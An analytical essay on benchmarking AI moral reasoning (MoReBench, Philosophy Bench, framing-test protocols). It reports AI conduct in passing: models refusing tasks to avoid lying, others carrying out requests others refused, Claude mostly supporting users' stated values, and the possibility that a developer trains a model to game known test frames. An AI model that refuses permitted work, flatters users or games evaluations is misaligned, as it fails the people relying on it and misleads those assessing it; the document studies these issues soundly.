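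*MoReBench* (2025), the most detailed attempt so far to grade moral reasoning, uses criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, someone must decide whether to force themselves to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. Some cover the considerations a good answer should identify, and others cover the clarity and logic of its reasoning or whether its advice is helpful and harmless. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed each list.

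A language model then decides whether a response meets each criterion. To get the top score, a response must meet every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. The 14 models tested, all from 2025, satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating conflicting considerations.

*MoReBench* aims for criteria that are neutral between conclusions, and it checks this with 30 scenarios. For each scenario, one group of experts wrote a good argument for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

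This check can't detect the bias it was meant to rule out. Suppose every list of criteria favored one side, so that arguments for the favored conclusion scored 0.7 and arguments for the other scored 0.4. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, each group would have argued for the favored side about half the time, and both groups would average about 0.55. A better check would measure the difference between the two arguments' scores within each scenario.

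A contested standard could also enter the scores in other ways. Two experts can agree that honesty and kindness both matter in the case of the meal and still weigh them differently. *MoReBench* also treats illegal advice as harmful, although many people think it is sometimes right to break an unjust law. 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A model's score therefore partly measures how well it agrees with these experts about ethics, though this doesn't make the criteria arbitrary.

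The scores also depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include and should not be tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged many criteria as breaking this rule and suggested replacements, which a second model reviewed. After Zhu and Lazar rewrote 44% of the criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same responses.

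Most of the rewriting changed what a criterion required, so this isn't a pure framing effect. But Zhu and Lazar also matched 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a human expert's version and a model's version made the same or nearly the same moral point. The same responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The human versions often added a demand, such as that a response consider something "honestly", or combined two requirements in one.

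Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about ethics better than the original scores suggested. They may be right, but broader criteria are easier to satisfy. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good at this kind of moral analysis as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar are inclined to think, or the new criteria are too general to show the difference. Almost every response may meet a criterion that nobody would dispute, such as considering everyone affected.

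A more basic limitation of grading the reasoning is that it can miss framing effects. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant changes to cases altered how many relevant features eight models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Verdicts are less stable, as the point-of-view edits to Reddit stories showed. A model could therefore list the same considerations in two frames and reach opposite verdicts. Both responses could receive full marks if the grading criteria are neutral between conclusions, and criteria that aren't neutral contain a view about which conclusion is right.

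Graders can avoid part of this problem by stating which moral theory they are using. *MoReBench* includes 150 further examples that require a model to reason within one of five moral theories, with criteria written for that theory. Models scored about 65% on average for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and 57% to 58% for virtue ethics and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still accept that a model has applied it correctly. But the score doesn't show which theory the model should apply when a user asks for advice.

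### Describing a model without grading it

Researchers can also describe what a model tends to do without calling it right or wrong. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) does this with 100 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to get around the rules of a cancer study to enroll a minor. Three models (Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) classify each response by majority vote as leaning toward consequentialism or deontology, the view that people have duties they should follow even when breaking them would have better results.

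Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a deontological principle, and often refused a task to avoid telling a lie. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out many requests that other models refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behavior more than the other models when the system prompt told it to follow a deontological or consequentialist approach. Across all the models, instructions to think in terms of duties had a stronger effect than instructions to think in terms of consequences.

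A profile like this can help people predict how a model will behave. A hospital that wants a model to refuse when a doctor asks it to bypass a protocol has some reason to prefer Opus 4.7 to Grok 4.2. Someone who thinks models should defer to their users might prefer Grok 4.2. Both can use the same profile because it doesn't depend on either of them being right.

The profile doesn't show why a model behaves as it does. A model that refuses to lie may be applying a rule against lying, or it may have weighed the damage that lies do to trust, which is a consequentialist reason. It may also have learned to refuse any request that resembles misconduct. Calling the model deontological in all three cases describes its behavior but may be wrong about its reasoning.

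Users also can't assume that the profile will hold in other circumstances. Gemini could behave quite differently under a business's own system prompt than it did on the benchmark. A model's behavior may also depend on the user's values. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* describes an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations in which Claude usually supported the values users expressed and strongly resisted their requests in only about 3% of cases. This is compatible with Claude's strict record on Philosophy Bench, since most people don't ask a chatbot to break rules, but it means the benchmark covers a small part of what the model does.

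The scoring also involves some judgment. The three scoring models come from companies whose models Brady was testing. A majority vote removes some of the random variation between them, but it wouldn't correct a bias they share, such as treating every refusal as a sign of respect for duty. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the lowest error rate, at 12.8%. Calling a response an error requires some standard of what the model should have done, so the benchmark is partly prescriptive.

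### A protocol for framing tests

Developers can combine these methods in a way that makes their limits easier to see. People who never see the model's answers should first decide which pairs of cases are equivalent. Otherwise, a developer can excuse a changed answer by claiming afterward that the two versions were different. The judges should hold different moral views, and developers should keep only the pairs that all of them consider equivalent. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a test of omission bias, uses a cheaper panel, in which a language model answers each version of a scenario in the role of five moral philosophers, one of them a strict utilitarian. If no role's answer changes between versions, that is some evidence that the versions are equivalent under all five theories. But the model playing the roles may be sensitive to the same frames as the model under test.

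Judging whether two versions of a case are equivalent is circular with either kind of panel. Requiring panel members to agree also removes the more controversial pairs, such as those in which the agent is "you" in one version and "John" in the other. The test then covers only the simplest frames, so developers should publish the rejected pairs to show what it leaves out.

The next step is to measure scatter by running each version many times with the settings ordinary users have. When a model is close to evenly split on a case, 50 answers to each version give the frame gap a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and 1,000 answers to each version give a margin of about 4 points. Developers who only want the average gap over 100 cases can get a margin of about 2 points with 50 answers per version. Scatter can be harmful even when there is no frame gap. If half of a model's answers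 to each version recommend reporting a colleague and the other half recommend staying silent, the frame gap is zero, but people with the same problem get opposite advice.

Developers should then report the gap separately for each type of frame, such as the order of the options, the narrator's point of view, or a description in terms of lives saved or lost. An overall average depends on how many tests of each type the researchers include. In Gemma's case, enough reordering tests would have hidden the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

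Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the report should include the average size of the gap regardless of direction. This figure needs a baseline, because random variation would make it larger than zero even if framing had no effect. With 50 answers per version and evenly split verdicts, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points. Developers can estimate the baseline for their own model by comparing two batches of answers to the same version. They still won't have a complete list of frames, and a company could train its model on the types of frame it expects in the test, though keeping some types secret would help for a while.

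Models should also be able to answer that a case has no clear answer. A forced choice can make indecision look like a flip, as it can with people choosing between kidney patients. This answer should be separate from refusing to respond and from asking for more information, which Kilov and colleagues treat as a skill. But a model that always said "no clear answer" would never flip, so developers need to watch for overuse. With four examples in its prompt, Gemma called 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them.

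A model's reported uncertainty may also have little to do with what it does. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four leading models dilemmas in which both options had serious moral drawbacks. According to a press release from Harvard's Ash Center, the models reported feeling conflicted but still made decisive choices. Developers could therefore ask a model whether a case has a clear answer and, in a separate conversation, what it would do if it had to choose. If it almost always makes the same choice in cases that it calls unclear, users who let it act for them should know this. The two answers don't show whether the case really lacks a clear answer, and offering the option to call it unclear may itself change how the model judges it.

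Finally, developers should separate uncontroversial cases from contested ones. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to poison an innocent co-worker, so developers can mark a model's answer as right or wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* similarly scores correctness only where the answer is unambiguous. In contested cases, developers would report only the gaps, the scatter and the share of "no clear answer" responses. The uncontroversial cases would expose model C, which calls everything permissible, and the model that always gives the opposite of the right verdict.

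Someone has to decide which cases are uncontroversial, and the people consulted may agree only because of who they are. A good score on these cases is weak evidence of how well a model judges contested ones, because it may have learned the easy answers from its training data. Two models could judge every uncontroversial case correctly, never change a verdict when a case is reframed, and give opposite verdicts on every contested case. They would get identical scores, so a hospital choosing between them would have to weigh the moral arguments about the contested cases itself.
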